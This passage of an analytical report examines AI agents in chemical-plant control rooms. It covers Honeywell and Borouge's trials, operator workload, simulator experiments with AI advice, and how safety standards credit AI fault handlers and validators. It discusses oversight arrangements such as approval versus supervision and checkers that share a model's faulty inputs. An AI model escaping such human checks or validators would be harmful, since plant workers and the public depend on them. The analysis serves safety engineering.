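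It is uncertain how far this applies to a validator in a process plant. Srinivasan and colleagues tested only Anthropic's models, on writing software and consulting proposals. On their other software task, a news recommender, the gaps were between 3 and 17 points, and diffusion of responsibility explained the gaps less well. A validator also has a clearer job than a programmer in a team, because it must accept or reject one action. Still, the reviewers in the study had much the same power to approve or refuse, and adding them did not reliably help.

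A second model that checks the first may also make the same mistakes. If 30% of proposals are unsafe and the second model misses one in ten of those, 3% of all proposals are unsafe and get through. If it makes the same errors about the plant as the first model and accepts half of the unsafe proposals, the figure is 15%. Choosing a model from a different company may reduce the overlap, but both models would still receive the same readings from a faulty thermometer, while a check that a valve exists does not use those readings.

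A language model could be more useful if it could object to proposals but not approve them. Fixed rules would check each proposal first, and the model could then refer doubtful ones to an operator, with its reasons. It could never allow an action that the rules had blocked. Too many objections would waste the operator's time, so the company would need to count them.

A language model could also help write the rules. *Validating ETCS Data with the B Mathematical Language* found language models useful for drafting and exploring, but left the verdict to fixed software and the review to people. At a process plant, a model could read the operating procedures and suggest actions to forbid. An engineer would accept or correct each suggestion, and the code would then apply the resulting rule the same way every time.

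## AI agents and operator numbers in the Borouge control room

The plastics maker Borouge has tested AI agents at its complex in Ruwais, Abu Dhabi. The agents are meant to detect abnormal conditions early and, in some cases, act on the control-room operator's behalf. Honeywell, the US company that supplies them, expects each operator to take on more of the plant as a result. One person might then be unable to cope if several units went wrong together, a problem that tests of validators do not cover.

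### From proof of concept to product

Borouge (2025) announced the project on 25 June 2025 as a proof of concept. It also promised a control room in which AI would run operations in real time and at full scale, which it called a first for petrochemicals. In its third-quarter results that October, Borouge (2025) named Yokogawa, the supplier at Yokkaichi, as a second partner.

On 7 January 2026 Borouge announced that it had completed the proof of concept with Honeywell, after trials in 2025. According to *Honeywell Powers Industry-First AI Autonomous Energy Facility* (2026), the test took place in a live production environment, and the results "indicate the potential" for up to 20% more efficiency, 20% less downtime and up to 15% lower operating costs. Borouge planned further demonstrations and was still considering whether to use the technology more widely at Ruwais.

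Honeywell (2026) introduced the product, Experion Cognition, on 9 June 2026. Jim Masso, head of its process automation business, said it "brings autonomous control rooms into production". But in the same announcement, Honeywell still described the work at Ruwais as a proof of concept, with more demonstrations to come, so Borouge had apparently not yet adopted the system permanently.

Honeywell planned to start selling Experion Cognition in the third quarter of 2026, but it is unclear whether it met that date. On 26 October it launched another industrial AI platform, which runs on technology from Nvidia and Dell, according to *Honeywell Launches Forge Plant Cognition* (2026). It is also unclear how the two products are related.

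Honeywell has been cautious with Forge Cognition, a similar product for buildings. It has an autonomous mode, but the company had not switched it on as of October 2026 (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Honeywell Technologies launches a 'brain behind the building' with Nvidia and Dell*). Honeywell's chief technology officer, Suresh Venkatarayalu, expected people to stay in the loop for another two to three years. A chemical plant is usually more dangerous than an office building, so it would be surprising if Honeywell gave the agents more freedom there.

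### How the agents work

Colin Hams, who manages the product at Honeywell, described it at a user conference covered in Control Global's *Honeywell previews Experion Cognition release* (2026). One agent looks for sensors that have frozen or drifted but trigger no alarm because their readings are still plausible. Another uses machine learning on past data to find unusual patterns across connected equipment, and a third applies fixed rules.

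A small language model running on the plant's own hardware turns written procedures into instructions the software can use. If no procedure exists, it prompts engineers to describe the steps. The plant's experts then verify each situation before operators see it. Hams said the model does not generate responses while the plant is running, because AI can hallucinate.

Honeywell's approach lets people check the response well before a fault occurs, whereas the designs by Gill and colleagues and by Schall check each proposal during the fault. However, people can only check responses to situations that somebody has already described, so unforeseen faults still go to the operator.

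Some of the actions are automatic, such as replacing the value from a drifted sensor with a calculated one, according to Control Global. This could protect a controller like the one at Yokkaichi from following a false level reading. But if the process has changed and the sensor is right, the software would replace a correct reading with a wrong estimate and hide the fault. Operators therefore need to see both values and know which one the control loop is using.

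### Measured results and projections

The figures in the announcements have different origins.

| Figure | Where it comes from | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts 12 minutes before an alarm, on average | Five events on one unit at a Texas refinery | Measured, preliminary |
| Alerts 5 to 10 minutes before an alarm, on average | Several pilots, including at Chevron and TotalEnergies | Measured, number of events unpublished |
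| Up to 20% more efficiency | Ruwais | Potential |
| 20% less downtime | Ruwais | Potential |
| Up to 15% lower operating costs | Ruwais | Potential |
| More responsibilities for each operator | Honeywell's launch announcement | Aim, with no number |

Honeywell first gave the 5-to-10-minute figure for an earlier product, Experion Operations Assistant, in a March 2026 announcement published by Aviation & Defence Universe as *Honeywell unveils commercial launch of AI-powered control room assistant following successful pilot* (2026). Experion Cognition includes that assistant, and the June announcement repeated the figure. Neither announcement links the figure to Borouge, so it is not evidence about Ruwais.

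A 20% cut in downtime would be hard to measure in a trial lasting a few months. Suppose a unit normally stops ten times a year, at random. A 20% cut would mean eight stops, but the unit would have eight or fewer in about a third of years even if nothing had changed. Borouge would need data from several years or from many similar units.

Other changes at Ruwais make the comparison harder. One of its plants had major maintenance shortly before the trials. Then on 5 April 2026 debris from an air-defence interception damaged the site and halted some units, according to Varghese's *Borouge suspends Ruwais production in Abu Dhabi after debris damage*. Borouge's operating rate averaged 60% in the second quarter of 2026 and 76% in the third, Sky News Arabia reported in *"بروج" تحقق نمواً في أحجام المبيعات بنسبة 22% في الربع الثالث* (2026). Comparing similar units with and without the agents over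 the same period would be fairer than comparing one year with the next.

The totals for Borouge's whole AI and digital programme don't measure the effect of its project with Honeywell. Borouge valued the programme's benefits at $573 million in 2024, before it announced that project, and the benefits came from more than 200 initiatives, including some in sales.

Borouge and Honeywell have not published which faults the agents handled, how many alerts were false, or how often operators overrode the agents. They also haven't listed which actions need an operator's approval, so outsiders can't tell how much of the work at Ruwais was advice and how much was automatic control.

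### What a few minutes' warning is worth

The most specific results come from TotalEnergies' refinery in Port Arthur, Texas. Honeywell (2025) reported that the assistant forecast five potential events on a delayed coking unit, which breaks down heavy oil, an average of 12 minutes before an alarm.

If operators normally have 20 minutes between an alarm and a hazard, a warning 5 to 10 minutes before the alarm gives them 25% to 50% more time. At Toledo, a warning that early would have come before naphtha reached the fuel gas mix drum, but it would also have added to the alarm flood.

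The average does not show how short the shortest warnings were. Five warnings of 2, 3, 5, 10 and 40 minutes also average 12 minutes, but three of them would leave the operator five minutes or less. To decide on staffing, a company needs the whole range of warning times and the number of events the software missed.

It also needs to know how many alerts were false. If the five forecasts at Port Arthur had been among 50 alerts, operators would have had nine false alerts for every useful one. False alerts are hard to count because an operator who acts on a warning may prevent the alarm, leaving no way to be sure it would have sounded. One solution is to run the software on old plant data and compare its alerts with the alarms that followed. Honeywell's product for buildings lets operators mark whether they agree with the AI's classification of each alarm. Similar records from a plant would help,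 although operators can be wrong too.

### More units for each operator

Honeywell says that Experion Cognition will ultimately increase "the operator's scope of responsibilities". It presents this as an answer to experienced staff retiring, and says the agents will help newer operators run a plant with knowledge comparable to a veteran's.

This doesn't have to mean dismissals. Honeywell's chief executive, Vimal Kapur, told a conference in November 2026 that "Physical AI is not about job replacement" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Honeywell Technologies CEO says 50 years of automation have gotten too complex*). A company can reduce the number of operators per unit by not replacing those who retire, or by adding units without adding operators. Borouge is expanding Ruwais, and Argus Media reports that the new units should raise its polymer capacity by 28%. Neither Borouge nor Honeywell has published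 how many units each operator covers now or would cover with the agents.

Hams's own figures are a reason to be careful. He said that an operator can supervise hundreds of variables when a plant is steady but can actively monitor only three to five during a start-up or an upset. Manual interventions can rise from a few an hour to hundreds. An operator with four units in trouble could therefore follow about one variable on each. A company that sets staffing by the workload on a normal day may have far too few operators on a bad day, particularly if they are new and have had little practice without the AI.

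### HSE's method for assessing a crew

HSE, the British regulator, faced a similar problem around 2000, when chemical companies were reducing their operating teams. It worried that smaller teams might lose control in an emergency, so it commissioned a method for assessing them, published as *Assessing the safety of staffing arrangements for process operations* (Brabazon and Conlin, 2001, Contract Research Report 348/2001). On its *Human factors* page, HSE calls the report essential guidance for assessing staffing before and after a change. HSE has no authority in Abu Dhabi, but Borouge could still use the method.

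The method concentrates on hazardous incidents rather than average workload. Assessors choose the worst credible upsets and work out whether the crew could detect each one, diagnose it and bring the plant back to a safe state in time. They follow decision trees of yes-or-no questions, such as whether someone is always watching the process and whether help would arrive soon enough. They also grade the organisation on ladders covering areas such as training, fatigue and teamwork.

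According to *HSE CRR 348/2001*, FABIG's summary of the report, the method identifies when too few people are controlling a process but doesn't calculate a minimum number. A company therefore has to propose a particular crew and test it, and can't use the method to find out how many operators it could remove. Conlin and O'Meara (2004) applied the method to a gas plant in Australia in *Assessing Longford Gas Plant 1 Staffing Arrangements*. The Energy Institute's user guide, *Safe Staffing Arrangements* (2004), extended it to automated plant.

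This example uses made-up times to show how AI warnings could affect such an assessment. A unit becomes dangerous 25 minutes after an alarm. The operator needs 2 minutes to notice the problem and 8 to diagnose it, and a field operator needs 10 more to reach and close a valve. In three of the four cases, the operator is busy with another unit for the first 10 minutes after the alarm or warning.

| Situation | When the valve is closed | Result |
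|---|---|---|
| Operator free, alarm only | 20 minutes after the alarm | 5 minutes to spare |
| Operator busy, alarm only | 30 minutes after the alarm | 5 minutes too late |
| Operator busy, AI warning 10 minutes before the alarm | 20 minutes after the alarm | 5 minutes to spare |
| Operator busy, AI warning 5 minutes before the alarm | 25 minutes after the alarm | No time to spare |

In this example, a busy operator needs the AI's warning to respond in time. The assessors should therefore repeat the test with no warning, and again with a warning that sends the field operator to the wrong valve. If the crew fails, the company could add an operator or install an interlock that closes the valve automatically.

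### One operator and four units

How often an operator is already busy depends on how many units that person covers and whether their problems are related. Suppose one operator covers four units, and each needs an hour of attention once a week. A week has 168 hours, so each of the other three units has a 1 in 168 chance of calling during the hour that the operator is busy. If the calls are independent, the chance that at least one of them does is:

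1 − (1 − 1/168)³ ≈ 1.8%

Four units produce 208 calls a year, so a call would arrive during another call about 3.7 times a year. This number rises quickly as the operator takes on more units.

| Units per operator | Calls a year | Chance of a second call during the hour | Overlaps a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 104 | 0.6% | 0.6 |
| 4 | 208 | 1.8% | 3.7 |
| 8 | 416 | 4.1% | 17 |
| 12 | 624 | 6.4% | 40 |

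Doubling the units from four to eight doubles the calls but more than quadruples the overlaps. If AI agents halved the calls from each unit, an operator with eight units would again have 208 calls a year, and about 4.3 would overlap with another. On these figures, the company could reasonably conclude that the AI had enabled one operator to handle twice as many units.

The calculation fails if the calls have a common cause. A power dip (a brief drop in voltage) can stop motors across a whole site. If it hits all four units, a second call is almost certain. The operator then has four hours of work at once, and the last unit waits three hours. With eight units, the last one waits seven hours, even if the AI has halved the number of calls on ordinary days.

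Shared causes matter even when they are uncommon. If one call in 20 comes from an event that affects every unit, then with four units the chance of a second call rises from 1.8% to about 6.7%. Units often share steam, cooling water and compressed air, and may also feed one another, as they did at Toledo. The falling debris at Ruwais, an unusual shared cause, also halted several units.

AI could help in such an event because software, unlike a person, can work on several units at the same time. But the plant's experts would first have to prepare and verify responses for many units failing together. These responses might also compete for the same limited steam or power.

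The agents can also cause problems on several units at once. Experion Cognition's components include a server, a knowledge base and a computer that runs the language model. If one installation serves all the units and fails, the operator loses its help on every unit. A faulty update could lead the agents to give the same bad advice on every unit, which would be harder to notice. Before widening anyone's responsibilities, a plant company could simulate a power dip with the agents switched off and see how many units the proposed crew can keep safe.

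## Control-room experiments with AI advice

Borouge's agents would handle the situations that experts have prepared for and leave the rest to operators, who would have less practice and perhaps more units to watch. Psychologists have doubted for decades that people can do this job well. Experiments in simulated control rooms now provide some evidence on this question, although most participants were students.

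### Why automation makes the operator's job harder

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge drew mainly on process control to argue that designers automate the tasks they understand and leave operators with the ones they can't work out how to automate. Operators then have to watch the automatic system and take over when it fails.

Taking over requires skills that fade without use. An experienced operator can move a process to a new level with a few adjustments, while a beginner makes it swing around the target. An operator who has only watched the process for years may control it like a beginner, and may be unable to tell whether an odd response comes from the fault or their own clumsy control. Because people take over only when something is wrong, they need more skill than usual.

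Operators also get worse at diagnosis, because people struggle to recall knowledge they rarely use. Bainbridge worried that the automated plants of her time relied on skills that operators had built up under manual control, and that the next generation would lack them. Anyone hired at Yokkaichi since 2022 may lack these skills.

Operators also need a current picture of the plant, including what they expect it to do next. Bainbridge noted that operators who controlled a process by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to build this picture. A person who takes over suddenly must act on much less information.

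Experiments had shown that monitoring is also hard, because even highly motivated people can't pay effective attention to a display for more than about half an hour if little happens on it. Alarms can alert operators to problems, but then somebody has to notice when the alarms fail. Checking a computer's decisions is even harder. If a company installed the computer because it makes decisions faster or better than a person, the operator can't verify each decision as it happens and can only judge whether the result seems acceptable.

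### Practice, displays and shared control

Bainbridge's simplest remedy was to let operators control the process by hand for a short period in each shift. Where that isn't practical, they need a simulator. A basic one can teach how the process behaves, but operators need a realistic one to learn fast and accurate reactions. They can't rehearse a fault that nobody has thought of, so she wanted training for extreme situations to teach general problem-solving rather than set responses to particular faults. Operators of the most reliable automation may need the most training, because they get so little practice on the job.

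Displays that show target values beside the measurements can help, but a control loop can hide a developing fault by compensating for it until the valve has no travel left. Bainbridge therefore wanted automatic systems to monitor for unusual movements and to fail obviously. She also suspected that a very easy display might teach operators less about the plant, because people remember information better when they have to think about it.

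Another option is for the computer to take over some tasks when the operator is overloaded. The early results that Bainbridge reviewed were mixed. People controlled a single loop better by hand, but an autopilot helped in a complex cockpit simulator. In another study, computer help made performance worse because people still made the decisions themselves and then also had to check the computer.

Abbas, Amazu and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing State of Operators and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support*, propose a version of shared control in which software would use plant data and the operator's on-screen actions to estimate whether the operator is likely to cope. If the operator seems unlikely to cope, the software could offer to automate part of the response.

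### Three faults at a simulated formaldehyde plant

The same European research project tested AI advice on a simulated plant that makes formaldehyde from methanol. *Managing the unexpected* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2025) describes 92 participants in four groups of 23. Most were master's students in chemical engineering, and the average age was 25. In *Lessons Learnt From Human-In-Loop Experimental Scenarios*, Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2024) report that the participants had an hour of training and an hour of tests. The project's other papers use data from some of the same participants, so they are not independent confirmation.

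Each participant dealt with three faults:

1. The automatic pressure control on a methanol tank fails, and the participant has to set the nitrogen flow by hand.
2. The tank's main nitrogen supply fails. The participant has to switch to a slow-starting backup and adjust the pump while waiting for it.
3. A temperature controller fails and causes an alarm flood. The participant has to keep the reactor from overheating for 18 minutes while a field operator repairs the cooling.

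The AI detected the fault, explained its likely consequences and listed the steps to take, but the participant made every change. It used a dynamic influence diagram, which is a network of probabilities linking measurements, faults, actions and outcomes over time. For each possible action aᵢ, it calculated an expected utility:

EU(aᵢ) = Σⱼ U(aᵢ, hⱼ) P(hⱼ | ε)

P(hⱼ | ε) is the probability that the plant is in state hⱼ, given the evidence ε, and U is the value of taking the action in that state. The AI recommended the action with the highest total. If the action needed an exact setting, a reinforcement learning program chose one. The participant saw that setting only if it fell within the range the diagram had calculated, and otherwise saw only the range.

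*Enhancing Control Room Operator Decision Making* (Mietkiewicz, Abbas and colleagues, 2024) compared participants who had AI advice with participants who had only on-screen procedures. With the first two faults, the group with AI advice recovered faster and set off fewer alarms. They took an average of 107 seconds to switch the nitrogen valve to manual with the first fault, compared with 276 for the other group, and 63 seconds with the second, compared with 267.

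The AI group acknowledged more alarms with the third fault, but there was no other statistically significant difference between these groups. Amazu and colleagues also fitted two statistical models to estimate each group's chance of success. Nearly everyone succeeded with the first fault, so the table shows only the second and third.

| Support | Second fault, Bayesian model | Second fault, logistic model | Third fault, Bayesian model | Third fault, logistic model |
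|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unranked alarms, paper procedures | 69% | 79% | 22% | 31% |
| Ranked alarms, paper procedures | 87% | 84% | 52% | 38% |
| Ranked alarms, on-screen procedures | 86% | 87% | 36% | 43% |
| Ranked alarms, on-screen procedures, AI | 91% | 89% | 31% | 45% |

For the third fault, the Bayesian model puts ranked alarms with paper procedures first, and the logistic model puts AI first. The logistic result is weak evidence for AI because the model used a single coefficient for group number (1 to 4), which forced the odds of success to change in the same direction from each group in the table to the next.

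The direct comparisons are more useful. In the alarm flood, participants with ranked alarms failed less often than those without (p = 0.034). This was one of 31 tests between those two groups. Seven looked significant, whereas chance alone would probably produce one or two. The experiment therefore offers more support for better alarms than for AI advice in the kind of upset that overwhelmed the Toledo operators.

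The researchers' observations may explain why the AI helped so little. A supervisor told participants to concentrate on the reactor alarm, but none of them ignored the other alarms. Across the experiment, several people didn't immediately notice the AI's suggestions, and some skipped crucial steps. Many preferred the on-screen procedures to the AI's suggestions. Those who tried to follow both sometimes thought they conflicted and stopped using the AI.

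The results are also relevant to Abbas and colleagues' plan to detect when an operator is struggling. The Bayesian model identified about 78% of failures, which is promising, but its best predictor was the total number of alarms in the run. That total is known only when the run ends, and a real control room would need the warning earlier.

### Workload and awareness

The evidence that AI reduced workload is weaker than the evidence that it improved performance. On a standard workload questionnaire, the AI group reported less frustration, but its overall workload score did not differ significantly. Mietkiewicz, Abbas and colleagues (2025), in *Physiological Impact Assessment of Decision Support Systems on Control Room Operators*, measured the physiological responses of 41 of the participants. Pupils were 5% to 9% smaller in the AI group, which suggests less mental effort. Pulse, skin temperature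 and sweating did not differ significantly between the groups.

The AI group also seems to have been less aware of what was happening at the plant. It scored lower when researchers asked about the situation during the test, although the groups' self-ratings afterwards did not differ significantly. Abbas and colleagues write in their abstract that awareness rose with AI, but their results section, which is the better guide, reports that it was lower.

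Mietkiewicz and colleagues suggest that awareness may fall as operators come to depend on the guidance. That is plausible, but an hour is a short time to become dependent. Participants with AI may simply have had less reason to look around the plant. Moreover, those in the AI group who followed the advice more closely tended to have higher awareness scores, perhaps because they were paying more attention to everything, including the AI.

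### When the advice is wrong

Over-reliance means following an automatic system when it is wrong. The formaldehyde experiment could not measure it, because Abbas and colleagues designed the tests so that the AI's advice was right. They also counted the distance between a participant's setting and the AI's as an error, but if the AI had misdiagnosed the fault, a participant who departed from its advice might have saved the plant. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) criticises the habit of treating variation in what people do as a liability, and calls that variation an indispensable asset.

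*Shadow operator* (2023) comes closer to testing this. In the experiment, software controlled load changes at a simulated air separation plant and sometimes made wrong decisions. Two operators had to take control quickly when it did. They took over at least 114 seconds after the software went wrong, partly because the effects took time to appear. The operator who had trained with the software reacted sooner and scored higher, but with only two people, the difference could easily reflect ability rather than training. The delay is still a useful warning, because both operators knew that taking over was their task.

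Explanations might help people notice bad advice, but they can also be wrong. *Explaining Process, Instrument and Data-Path Causes in Plain Language* (2026) warns that language models can name the wrong cause or quote a number that nobody measured. In its design, fixed detectors make the diagnosis and a language model only words the explanation. Six rules then check the explanation, for example that every number in it appears in the evidence. Of 50 explanations that passed, the author judged 46 to be faithful to the evidence. All four failures came from one small model. The observed failure rate of 8% is compatible with a true rate between about 2% and 19%.

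A faithful explanation can also support a wrong diagnosis. In *A Large Language Model Enhanced Fault Diagnosis Framework for Chemical Processes*, Liang and Sin (2026) used language models to turn the output of diagnostic software into reports for operators. In one example, the report named fault 15 as the most likely, with a confidence of about 30%, and listed two alternatives, one of which was the true fault. Another language model, acting as judge, gave the report full marks for quality.

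The high mark is defensible because the report described the diagnosis as uncertain and advised the operator to check for symptoms of the other faults. But clear, good writing isn't evidence that the report's first answer is correct. No operators graded the reports, so the test doesn't show whether anyone would have followed the advice to check.

Explanations that point to particular measurements have a similar weakness. In *Explainability for Fault Detection System in Chemical Processes*, Gravanis, Kyriakou and colleagues (2026) applied two explanation methods to the same fault classifier. The methods usually picked out the same measurements, but in some cases one came closer to the root cause. An operator who saw only the other explanation might have started looking in the wrong place.

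Researchers could test over-reliance directly by adapting the design of *When LLMs Sit Above Diagnostic Tools* (2026), in which a language model diagnoses a simulated plant fault unaided, then again after receiving advice from a diagnostic tool. Repeating this with operators, and making some of the advice deliberately wrong, would show how often advice leads them to correct a mistaken diagnosis and how often it leads them to abandon a correct one.

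### How far the results apply to real operators

The formaldehyde experiment is good evidence that correct advice helps beginners with faults the software covers, which is relevant to Honeywell's hope that AI will support newer operators. It is weaker evidence about experienced operators, who might gain less from the advice but be quicker to spot a bad suggestion.

The experiment can't test Bainbridge's main concern. The students had no long-practised skills to lose, and they hadn't spent months watching the AI get everything right. They also knew that something would go wrong within about 15 minutes, so they were probably more alert than an operator on a quiet night shift.

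The groups were also small, with about 21 usable results in each. A comparison of groups this size would reliably detect a rise in the success rate from 35% to about 77%, but would often miss a smaller rise. The lack of a clear benefit in the alarm flood therefore doesn't rule out a useful one.

These experiments often rely on students. Abbas and colleagues cite a nuclear study in which decision support cut both errors and decision time by 25%, but its 32 participants were graduate students. *A Methodology for Evaluating Operator Usage of Machine Learning Recommendations*, by contrast, describes an experiment with experienced power-grid operators in a replica control room at a US national laboratory. Because of Covid restrictions, the operators took part one at a time instead of as a crew.

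A better experiment for process plants would use working crews and last for months. The AI would usually be right, but the researchers would occasionally introduce a wrong proposal on a simulator. They would also test the crews' manual control at the beginning and end to measure any loss of skill.

### Ten minutes to approve an action

The value of an operator's approval depends on how much time the operator has to review the action. Suppose an alarm sounds ten minutes before a plant reaches a safety limit. The AI needs one minute to propose and check an action. The process takes two minutes to respond, so the action has to start within eight minutes of the alarm.

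Suppose an operator who has been following the unit needs two minutes to judge the proposal, and one who has not needs five minutes before that to work out what the plant is doing. These times are invented, but in the formaldehyde experiment, students without AI averaged more than four minutes before their first action.

| Operator's situation | Ready to approve or refuse | Time left before minute 8 |
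|---|---|---|
| Following the unit | Minute 3 | 5 minutes |
| Free, but not following the unit | Minute 7 | 1 minute |
| Busy elsewhere for the first 3 minutes | Minute 10 | None; 2 minutes late |

In the first case, the operator can refuse the proposal, wait a minute for another and still have time to judge it, so approval is a real check. In the second, the operator has time to judge one proposal, but a replacement would arrive at minute 8, too late to consider. Refusing the first proposal would therefore probably let the plant trip. In the third, the operator can approve in time only by skipping the assessment, which makes approval a formality.

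If the operator only supervises, the AI acts at minute 1. This is better when the action is right, because nobody has to wait. But suppose the action is wrong and immediately doubles the speed at which the plant approaches the limit. The remaining nine minutes shrink to four and a half, so the plant reaches the limit at minute 5.5. The operator who was following the unit could reverse the action at minute 3, and the reversal would take effect half a minute before the limit. The other two operators would still be working out what had happened when the safety system tripped the plant.

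Approval therefore protects better than supervision against a harmful action, but less well against delay. Neither would be a dependable safety layer here, because the operator has only ten minutes to respond. According to the Purdue course, engineers can count on an operator's response only when about 20 minutes are available for it.

Even when operators have enough time to check proposals, approving them can become a habit. If the AI is wrong once in 100 proposals, an operator who sees one proposal a shift and works 180 shifts a year would see, on average, fewer than two wrong ones a year. Bainbridge warned against making a computer fail more often just to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting it. Deliberately wrong proposals belong in simulator sessions, where operators know to expect them.

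A plant company can also look at how operators approve real proposals. If a proposal takes two minutes to assess and operators usually accept it within ten seconds, they aren't checking it. A low refusal rate is as ambiguous as the fall in manual intervention at Fadhili, but the simulator sessions can help interpret it. Operators need to see the original measurements, because if they rely only on the AI's summary, they would repeat any mistake in it.

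Another solution is to give the operator more time. Bainbridge suggested that well-practised manual responses could "buy time" in some failures, and an AI could do the same. The company might let it make a small, reversible cut in feed at minute 1 without approval, but require approval for anything larger. If the cut halved the speed at which the plant approached its limit from minute 3 onward, the plant would reach that limit at minute 17 instead of minute 10. The main action could then start as late as minute 15, and even the operator who was busy elsewhere would have five minutes to spare. Engineers would have to test the holding action carefully, because a feed cut can cause harm. At Toledo, cutting the light crude sent a surge of vapour up the tower.

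## What safety standards and the 2025 joint guidance allow

When engineers calculate a plant's accident risk, they often count the operator's response to alarms as one of the safeguards. A company that gives this job to AI has to redo the calculation, and may not be able to give the AI the same credit as the operator. Cybersecurity agencies from seven countries have published advice on AI in control systems, and some designs that validate an action before carrying it out conflict with that advice.

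### Which safeguards engineers can count

IEC 61511 is the international standard for safety instrumented systems in the process industries. Engineers who follow it compare the risk of each possible accident with a target and work out how reliable the safety system must be to meet that target. One method is layer-of-protection analysis (LOPA), but it appears in an informative annex, so companies may use another method (IEC, 2016).

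After an explosion at the Buncefield fuel depot in 2005, a British group of regulators, companies and unions explained how to apply LOPA. The Process Safety Leadership Group's *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites* (2009), which works from the standard's first edition, gives a formula that simplifies to:

f = Σᵢ Fᵢ × Eᵢ × PFDᵢ₁ × PFDᵢ₂ × … × Cᵢ

Here f is the number of accidents a year, and Fᵢ is how often cause i occurs. Eᵢ is the chance that the plant is in a state where the cause can do harm, such as when someone is filling the tank. Each PFD is the probability that one protection layer fails when needed. Cᵢ covers other conditions, such as whether a leak ignites.

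Multiplying the probabilities is correct only if the layers fail independently. If an alarm and an automatic trip use the same sensor, a broken sensor disables both. The group therefore applies three tests to every layer:

- It must be effective. It has to detect the danger, determine the response and act in time, without help from another layer.
- It must be independent of the cause of the accident and of the other layers.
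- It must be auditable. The company has to test it, check that it has not degraded and keep the records.

Engineers also need evidence of how often the layer works when needed. If an alarm comes through the ordinary control system, they may not assume that the response fails less often than 1 time in 10. To claim a lower failure rate, the company must build and assess the whole function, including the operator's part, as a safety instrumented function. The standard grades these functions by safety integrity level (SIL). A SIL 1 function fails between 1 time in 10 and 1 time in 100, and each higher level fails a tenth as often.

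### What the operator contributes to the calculation

In a hypothetical example, a reactor overheats when it loses cooling. The cooling fails 0.1 times a year, the operator's response to the alarm fails 1 time in 10, and the safety system fails 1 time in 100.

| Arrangement | Calculation | Accident frequency |
|---|---|---|
| Operator and safety system | 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 | Once in 10,000 years |
| Operator removed, no independent replacement | 0.1 × 0.01 | Once in 1,000 years |
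| Independent AI handler that fails 1 time in 10 | 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 | Once in 10,000 years |
| The same AI, but a fifth of cooling failures also disable it | (0.02 + 0.08 × 0.1) × 0.01 | Once in about 3,600 years |
| AI that earns no credit and can itself cut off the cooling | (0.1 + 0.088) × 0.01 | Once in about 530 years |

The last row uses a limit from IEC 61511. Engineers may not assume that a control system fails dangerously less than once in 100,000 hours, or 0.088 times a year, unless the system is built to that standard. An AI that runs on its own control system and could close the cooling valve would therefore add a second cause of accidents almost as frequent as the first.

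Whether once in 1,000 years is acceptable depends on the accident. The Process Safety Leadership Group cites British criteria for environmental harm, under which a "major" accident, such as one that forces local people to evacuate, is unacceptable if it happens more than once in 10,000 years. The original arrangement is at that limit, and removing the operator's response would make the accident ten times more frequent than the limit allows. For a "severe" accident, one category lower, the limit is once in 100 years. The company could remove the operator's response and stay within that limit, but it would have to show that it had reduced the risk as far as was reasonably practicable.

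The company could also restore the original figure without AI. It could add an interlock, with its own sensor and valve, that fails no more than 1 time in 10, or upgrade the safety system so that it fails only 1 time in 1,000.

### Whether an AI fault handler could count

An AI fault handler could meet the effectiveness test if it detects a fault, chooses a response and carries it out in time. Independence is harder to achieve, because the AI would typically read measurements from the distributed control system and send setpoints back over the same network. In the simplest form of layer of protection analysis (LOPA), a safeguard that shares a sensor, valve or person with the cause of the accident does not count as an independent protection layer.

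The effect of the AI sharing equipment with the control system depends on the fault. If the cooling pump breaks, the thermometer and the network still work, so the AI can detect the rising temperature and cut the feed. If the control system fails and shuts the cooling valve, the AI may lose both its data and its means of acting. If the thermometer reads too low, the control loop reduces the cooling and the AI detects nothing wrong.

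Systems that run on separate computers can also fail together if they rely on the same plant model. For example, engineers might use one model to tune the control loops, train the AI and build the digital twin. If the reaction releases more heat than the model predicts, the control loops, the AI's proposal and the digital twin's check could all be wrong.

The Process Safety Leadership Group does allow a more detailed analysis. Under it, the ordinary control system may provide at most one protection layer if it caused the problem, but may provide two, such as an automatic response and an alarm, if it did not. In the group's illustration, the two functions share only the central processor, and each has its own sensor, input card, output card and valve. Some companies refuse to count two functions on one processor as two layers.

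For a broken cooling pump, a company might therefore be able to count both an AI handler and the operator's response to a separate alarm as protection layers. If each failed 1 time in 10, the accident frequency would fall to once in 100,000 years. To count as a separate layer, the operator would need to notice the alarm and act without relying on the AI. An operator who only approves the AI's proposals belongs to the same layer as the AI, because the operator would have nothing to approve if the AI proposed nothing.

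A company can claim a risk reduction factor of no more than ten for one layer in the ordinary control system, however good the AI is. It also cannot use years of good performance to claim a failure rate for that system below the standard's limit. These rules may undervalue a very reliable AI. The limit exists because changes to ordinary control systems may not get the scrutiny that the standard requires for safety systems. That concern also applies to AI, especially to cloud models that providers update.

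AI that only gives advice receives no separate credit either. The group treats software aids as part of the operator's reliability, and warns against unrealistic claims when operators depend on those aids. Honeywell's early warnings could therefore make a plant safer without changing the figure in its LOPA.

Auditing the AI would also take work. By the formula used earlier for validators, the AI would have to handle 29 random test faults without a failure to support a claim that it fails no more than 1 time in 10. The claim would hold only until the model or the plant changed.

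### The validator as a second checker

A validator can make the AI less likely to cause an accident by blocking harmful actions. It is not a protection layer by itself, because it does not detect that a reactor is overheating or cool the reactor down.

The Process Safety Leadership Group has rules for a similar situation, in which one person checks another's work. A check earns credit only if it is formally required, independent, effective and recorded. The group grades the checker's dependence on the first person from low to complete, and finds that checking often reduces risk less than people expect. A check has no benefit if both people use the same wrong information.

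A validator can be independent for one type of error and dependent for another. Schall's code can catch a tag that the language model invented, but not an error in a diagram that the model also used. A digital twin can catch a bad calculation, but not a false temperature reading that it shares with the model. Giving the twin its own sensor would help it catch the false reading, but not an error in its own equations.

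The group also notes that if completing a task prompts the check, a forgotten task may go unchecked. Similarly, if the AI overlooks a fault and proposes nothing, the validator has nothing to reject. A company therefore needs alarms and trips that work without a proposal from the AI.

### The joint guidance of December 2025

On 3 December 2025, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), Australia's cyber security centre and seven partner agencies published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* for companies that run critical infrastructure. Operational technology (OT) is the computers that monitor or control physical equipment, including a plant's distributed control system. The advice is voluntary and does not override existing law.

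The table compares its wording with the designs described earlier. Most of these designs have run only in simulation, so the conflicts would arise if a company used them on a real plant.

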